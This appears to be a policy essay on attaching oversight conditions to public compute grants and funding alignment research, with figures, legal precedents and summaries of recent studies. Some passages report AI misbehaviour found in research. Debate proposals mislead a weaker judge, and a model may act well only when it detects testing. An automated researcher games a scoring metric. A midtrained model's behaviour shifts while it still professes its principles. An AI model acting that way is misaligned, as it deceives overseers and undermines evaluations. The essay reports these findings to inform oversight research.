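Suppose a programme offers a startup 1 million GPU-hours, worth $2 million at $2 each, but requires it to spend a fifth of them on checks that it considers useless. The checks cost the startup $400,000, administration another $150,000 and disclosure $250,000. On these invented figures, the startup comes out $1.2 million ahead and should accept. It would refuse if it had to publish a method that it valued at $2 million.

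How much the recipient values the compute time matters as much as the grant's terms. A startup with only low-priority experiments to run might value a GPU-hour at $0.50. The grant would then be worth $500,000, and the useless checks would cost $100,000. With the same administration and disclosure costs, the startup would gain nothing.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The same grant would cover about 26 minutes of that spending. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026. If a new model raised annual revenue by 1%, delaying its release by a day to finish an outside evaluation would cost about $2.2 million in revenue, more than the grant is worth.

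A far larger grant would not change the answer much. If research accounts for about $20 billion of Anthropic's yearly computing, raising oversight's share by one percentage point would cost $200 million a year. All of Isambard-AI's time, worth $95 million, would cover less than half of that. A company this size would therefore accept only conditions that cost it almost nothing, mostly ones it already met.

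Governments can offer large developers things other than compute, such as tax breaks, loan guarantees and faster permits for data centres. Conditions on those would be more likely to change what a frontier developer does.

### What does the law allow?

American grant rules, in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, let agencies attach specific conditions to an award, inspect the related records, and suspend or end the award if the recipient doesn't comply. Conditions that reach beyond the funded work are legally riskier. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups that received money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, a condition that governed what they said outside the funded programme. A rule about computing jobs run on a public machine should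 be safe, but a company might challenge a rule requiring it to endorse an official view of AI risk.

Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 gives public authorities a reason to look for additionality. Before giving a subsidy, they must consider several principles, including that it should change the recipient's behaviour and should not normally cover costs the recipient would have paid anyway. An earmark that let a company move its existing checks onto AIRR would be hard to justify under either principle. The Act also lets an authority recover a subsidy that the recipient uses for the wrong purpose.

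Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless an exemption applies. The research exemption caps the share of a project's cost that the state may cover, and the caps are lowest for large companies.

Different rules apply when a government buys computing, as EU countries plan to do from the gigafactories. The 2014 directive on public procurement, which binds national buyers, allows only conditions that relate to the subject of the contract. A government could require an operator to host judges and keep job logs for the computing time it bought, but it would struggle to justify rules about how the operator's private customers train their models.

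### The CHIPS Act precedent

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise American chip manufacturing, with conditions that extend beyond the factories the money helped to build. For ten years, recipients may not substantially expand chip production in China and certain other countries. A "technology clawback" also bars them from some joint research and licensing with foreign organisations that the government considers a threat. A company that violates the clawback can lose its entire subsidy, according to the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*.

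The clawback works as a model for oversight because it forbids specific activities and sets the penalty in advance. The rule on share buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares, was much weaker. Recipients could not spend the subsidy on buybacks, but a promise to avoid them altogether was optional, and officials only gave preference to companies that made it. BAE Systems received one of the first awards, worth $35 million, while it was running a buyback programme worth billions. A rule that covered only the subsidy changed little, because companies can move cash between uses as easily as computing time.

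Governments may also drop conditions later. AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, says that many of the Act's conditions were never legally binding and that officials rolled them back while implementing the Act. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, and the deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms from $2.2 billion that the company had already received.

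The largest chipmakers applied despite the conditions. In February 2024 the commerce secretary said that makers of the most advanced chips had asked for over $70 billion, while the department planned to give them about $28 billion. Each company was competing for billions of dollars, so their interest is weak evidence of how a startup would respond to the same terms for $2 million of computing.

### How strict should the terms be?

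AI Now argues for very strict terms. It wants Congress to repeal subsidies for AI companies and data centres, and to attach binding conditions to any support that remains. Companies that broke the conditions would automatically lose support in proportion to the breach. Repeat offenders would have to repay the support with interest and would be ineligible for more. Officials would check compliance against independent data rather than take a company's word, and would apply limits to the whole corporate group so that companies could not use subsidiaries to avoid them.

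Most of AI Now's conditions concern energy, jobs, executive pay and local consent, and none requires oversight of training. Its enforcement rules would still suit an oversight condition, though independent data would be harder to find. An auditor can check job claims against wage records, but no comparable public record exists for the use of AI critics.

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues from the history of US railways that governments should set public obligations before they support AI infrastructure. In the nineteenth century, the US government gave railway companies land and cheap long-term loans. It secured low rates for its own freight but did nothing for farmers in towns with only one line, some of whom paid up to twice as much per unit of weight as customers on longer routes with competing railways. In 1887, 25 years after the first of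 these subsidies, Congress created a regulator to deal with such abuses.

Brookings's point about timing also applies to oversight, although the obligation it has in mind is fair access for other businesses, which would not make anyone supervise a model more closely. A government has the most influence before it hands over the compute, especially when applicants want far more compute than it has, as happened with Sovereign AI.

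The usual objection to requiring oversight is that heavy terms drive applicants away. Davies and Vipra favour conditions, including safety testing, but warn that overly restrictive ones could deter valuable research. America's SBIR grants support that warning, since their rules apparently deter many winners from seeking the larger second award. Companies with other sources of money are the most likely to decline, and they may be the strongest applicants. Losing them would matter less if they had planned to take the compute and skip the oversight.

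Fixed costs burden small projects most. Suppose complying with a full set of conditions costs $50,000. That is 2.5% of a $2 million Sovereign AI grant, but two and a half times the value of a 10,000 GPU-hour Gateway grant, which is worth about $20,000, so a university group would be better off without the Gateway grant. A programme could ask small projects only for a one-page plan and open publication, and reserve random audits and outside evaluation for the largest grants.

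## What oversight research and model training can public compute support?

Proposal (b) would fund research that makes oversight cheaper or better. Companies have reason to underfund this research because their rivals can use the results too. Frontier developers pay for some independent work. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, about what the company spends on computing in 80 minutes. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing.

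### What would a grant of GPU-hours buy?

Comparing two oversight methods fairly takes many training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance. Suppose a university group compares debate with a single critic on three open models and trains each combination five times, making 30 runs in total. If each run takes 240 GPU-hours, as in the DecomposeRL fact-checking project with its large judge, the experiment needs 7,200 GPU-hours and fits within a British Gateway grant. If each run takes 10,368 GPU-hours, as for the RubricEM research assistant, the experiment needs about 311,000 GPU-hours.

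| Grant in GPU-hours | Value at $2 each | Runs the size of DecomposeRL | Runs the size of RubricEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 41 | Just short of one |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 416 | 9 |
| 1 million | $2 million | 4,166 | 96 |

An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough for a proper experiment on small models, and 100,000 is enough for a few serious runs but not many repeats. With 1 million, a group could complete the 30-run comparison at the larger size three times.

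GPU-hours help much less when an experiment depends on a company's model. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes a debate experiment by a London research team. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. An open model then judged the results in half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, for about $3.

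At those prices, the debaters for the team's 28 questions would cost $14,000 and the judge $84. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours could cover the judge for 20,000 questions, but the team would need another $10 million for the debaters. The team could instead run an open model as the debater on the public machine, but it would then learn less about the models that companies sell.

### The Alignment Project

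Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of technical alignment and oversight projects, spent about $12 million on them the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in over 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, about one in 13 applications, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners had by then raised the total to £27 million. That averages £450,000 a project, which would buy about 300,000 GPU-hours if a team spent it all on compute.

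The project offers computing as well as cash. The UK government's notice for the first call, *The Alignment Project*, promised dedicated computing from Amazon Web Services, and the institute can also provide credits for companies' models. Each team can get advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers. This mix suits oversight research better than GPU-hours alone, since a team studying debate could pay its staff, rent chips and query a frontier model under one grant.

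When the institute announced the awards in February 2026, it planned to open a second round that summer, but the programme had closed by August. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's page, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Its earlier Challenge Fund gave up to £200,000 per project and considered requests for computing case by case. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money, and the institute normally paid monthly in arrears after teams reported on their milestones, according to its *Grants* page. A public compute programme could likewise release GPU-hours after teams report on their milestones.

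Many of the questions in the Alignment Project's research agenda concern scalable oversight and debate, though the awards cover a wider range of topics. The institute explains in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that the agenda's focus partly reflects what its own teams and collaborators had worked on.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the grantees whose work is closest to oversight during training. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. A Stanford project will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The answer could help developers decide which human labels are worth buying.

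Other projects are further from training. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that can do this might behave well only during a test, which would weaken the outside evaluations that a compute programme might require. A group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. Theoretical work like this needs funding for salaries far more than access to a supercomputer.

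The AI Security Institute has also given outside researchers time on Isambard-AI. One result is *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an alignment study from Geodesic Research, which is funded by charity. According to its acknowledgements, the work was possible only because of the institute's grant of computing time. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but Geodesic is small and has no large machine of its own, so it is plausible that the study would not have happened without the grant. The government's chips covered only part of what the study needed, since the researchers also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and run AI judges.

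### What have the debate experiments found?

Arcadia Alignment's debate study is an early result from the Alignment Project's grants. The team wanted to know what happens when a model learns to win debates. Because outsiders cannot retrain Claude, the team sampled several solutions from it and kept the one the judge rated highest. This method, called best-of-N, imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model's weights.

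On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's rating alone made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. The judge was weaker than Claude, so some of the solutions it rated highest were just good at misleading it. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further. Debate also helped on a set of visual puzzles. On formal mathematical proofs, the proposer's reply lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

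The team then applied the same selection to the critic, keeping the critiques that did most to turn the judge against a solution. This made no measurable difference to accuracy. If the same is true in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic instead of training one. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, training the critic used about half of each batch, so a fixed critic could considerably reduce the compute debate needs.

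It is too early to rely on that result. The main experiments used only 28 questions, the debaters could not reason privately before answering, and the judge gave its verdict in a single word. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick for fooling the judge and use it across many questions. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs, and a grant of GPU-hours would help most with that comparison.

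### Training a complete model on a public machine

Governments can also support oversight research by paying for a model that anyone can study. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, a family of open language models. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the project was prompted by the launch of CSCS's Alps supercomputer, which has 11,000 Nvidia chips. The team wanted to test whether a publicly funded machine could handle AI training on this scale.

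The first Apertus models came out in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in over 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025), the models' technical report, states that CSCS granted the computing time. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training the larger model took over 6 million GPU-hours across about three months. That much computing would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 46 days and cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

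A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the larger model:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a sixteenth of the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53. Dividing it by 6 million GPU-hours gives about 290 trillion useful operations per second per chip, somewhat below the 400 trillion assumed earlier. At this rate, the smaller model would need about 690,000 GPU-hours. A Sovereign AI grant of 1 million GPU-hours could train a model of that size from scratch and leave about 310,000 for oversight experiments.

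*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extends the same models to handle images and sound. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the team trained the models on preference pairs of better and worse answers, which AI judges had scored against written criteria. Finally, the team trained only the smaller model to follow the Apertus charter, a published set of principles for how the models should behave.

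People also tested the models by hand before release on risks ranging from weapons to defamation. Apertus is unusual mainly for how much of the process outsiders can inspect. Its oversight wasn't especially heavy, since none of the training stages used debate.

The team has released the weights after each main stage of training, along with the data, the code, the preference pairs and the judges' instructions. Anyone can therefore read what the judges had to look for, which a company's billing records would not show. Another group could take the weights from just before preference training, replace the AI judge with a debate, and compare the result with the released model, without repeating the 6 million GPU-hours of earlier training.

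The project also used only openly available data, excluded sources with restrictive licences, and respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training, even for text copied before they opted out. Xu and colleagues present these rules as the project's own commitments, guided by Swiss and European standards.

A government that commissioned its own model could, for example, require a judge to score a minimum share of training episodes and people to re-check a published sample. Checking compliance would be easier than with a private company because the government could insist on keeping the records. If closer supervision added 20% to the computing for a model like the larger Apertus, it would use an extra 1.2 million GPU-hours, worth $2.4 million, or about half of the largest grant that the EU's AI Factories offered companies in 2025.

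Apertus is part of a wider European effort, which includes EuroLLM, to build fully open models that comply with the EU's AI Act. Researchers can use these models to show publicly how a method works, but not whether it works at the frontier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than models whose developers release only the weights.

### Do results from small models carry over to larger ones?

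The main objection to proposal (b) is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a stronger one. In one of the most direct tests of this, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The paper scored each method from 0 (the strong model did no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching).

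Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding.

These experiments used a strong model with only 4 billion weights and a teacher with 0.5 billion. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only that one method, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about other methods. But it also found that its automated researchers tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they had, which is a good reason to expect more failures of this kind.

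Small models can also make a method look useless when it has some effect on larger ones. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to shape a model's motives before post-training by feeding it many documents about how it should behave. If this worked reliably, developers might need less supervision later. The documents had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion weights, however many documents the researchers used, but they did affect models with 12 billion weights or more. A team that could afford only the smallest model would have missed the effect.

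The effect was fragile even in the larger models. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion weights on documents about a charter of fair rules, then taught it to assign ships to trading routes. When its later training examples fitted both the charter and simple profit-seeking, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The altered model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

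The midtrained models were similarly easy to sway at every size from 12 billion weights up. Research like this could be very valuable for a government to support, because every developer can learn from it not to rely on a weak safeguard. It also needs little compute. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 110 billion weights on 2 billion tokens takes roughly 1,300 GPU-hours at the rate the Apertus team achieved, so a Gateway grant would cover about seven such runs.

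The compute needed to test a method rises quickly with model size. Suppose a group tests two methods on three models, each ten times larger than the last, and repeats each test three times. If a run takes 240 GPU-hours on the smallest model and GPU-hours rise in proportion to size, the tests take 1,440 GPU-hours on the smallest model, 14,400 on the next and 144,000 on the largest. The largest model accounts for 90% of the total. Programmes could therefore give many groups small grants to try out ideas, and save the large grants for ideas that have already worked on more than one small model.

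Supporters of proposal (b) can reply that outside researchers are no longer confined to tiny models. Baines and colleagues worked with an open model of about 110 billion weights, and Arcadia Alignment used a commercial model as its debater. This narrows the gap with AI companies but doesn't close it. Paying customers can collect Claude's answers, but only Anthropic could try a new training method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production system. Baines and colleagues also warn that their methods may differ from what companies do now, and say that more openness from companies would help settle the question.

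GPU-hours cannot provide that kind of access, but a government could negotiate for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project. In a future round, the institute could ask them to test the most promising methods on their own models and publish the results, including the failures. The companies would not have to adopt a method even if its test succeeded.

### Are researchers short of computing time or of something else?

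Some alignment researchers lack computing time. Arcadia's team won a grant from the Alignment Project and then applied to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for more money for computing. But the team also had to hire seven researchers at once. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes paying 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal as a test. Those tests alone cost around $10,000, or half the market value of a Gateway grant.

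The Alignment Project's grant at the ELLIS Institute fully supports five researchers for two years. Free supercomputer time would not have paid their salaries. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that human researchers' time is still the bottleneck in fixing alignment failures, because someone has to propose each method, run the experiment and check that the fix works more widely without making the model less capable.

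Specialist advice is also scarce. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, helped develop the theory of debate. He announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start an alignment non-profit. Money alone may not be enough to replace people with his experience quickly.

Automated researchers could shift the shortage from people to computing. The ones Anthropic ran cost about $22 an hour each, including the cost of training their models, and a group with enough chips could run many at once. People would still have to check the work. In Anthropic's experiment, one automated researcher found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic's staff caught this and disqualified the result. They suggest that checking experiments may become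 a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

Oversight research is also short of problems with reliable answers, which researchers need to measure whether a judge is right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debate on code, logic and mathematics problems, reports that machine-made labels in existing datasets were often wrong. The researchers abandoned three datasets for this reason and greatly improved the labels in another. They found several others too easy for current models. A programme could pay experts to write and check a set of hard problems once and then publish it, which would help every group that studies oversight.

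There is also little research on helping people keep up with large volumes of AI output. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no research on scaling human oversight to the code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. Studying that problem would need reviewers' time as well as compute.

Charitable funders can pay for both. Resolution, the alignment organisation formerly known as Sequent, has $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's total, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. It plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. The AI Safety Fund makes smaller grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million, including one studying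 oversight of networks of AI agents.

A public compute programme could get much of the same benefit by pairing GPU-hours with a modest cash grant. Suppose a group needs 100,000 GPU-hours, worth $200,000, plus $150,000 for a researcher and $50,000 for expert labels. A programme that supplied only compute would cover half the cost, but the project could not start until the group found the other $200,000. The AI Security Institute is well placed to offer both, since it has its own share of AIRR and experience of running grants. But with the Alignment Project closed, a new team that gets time on Isambard-AI may have to find money for salaries elsewhere.
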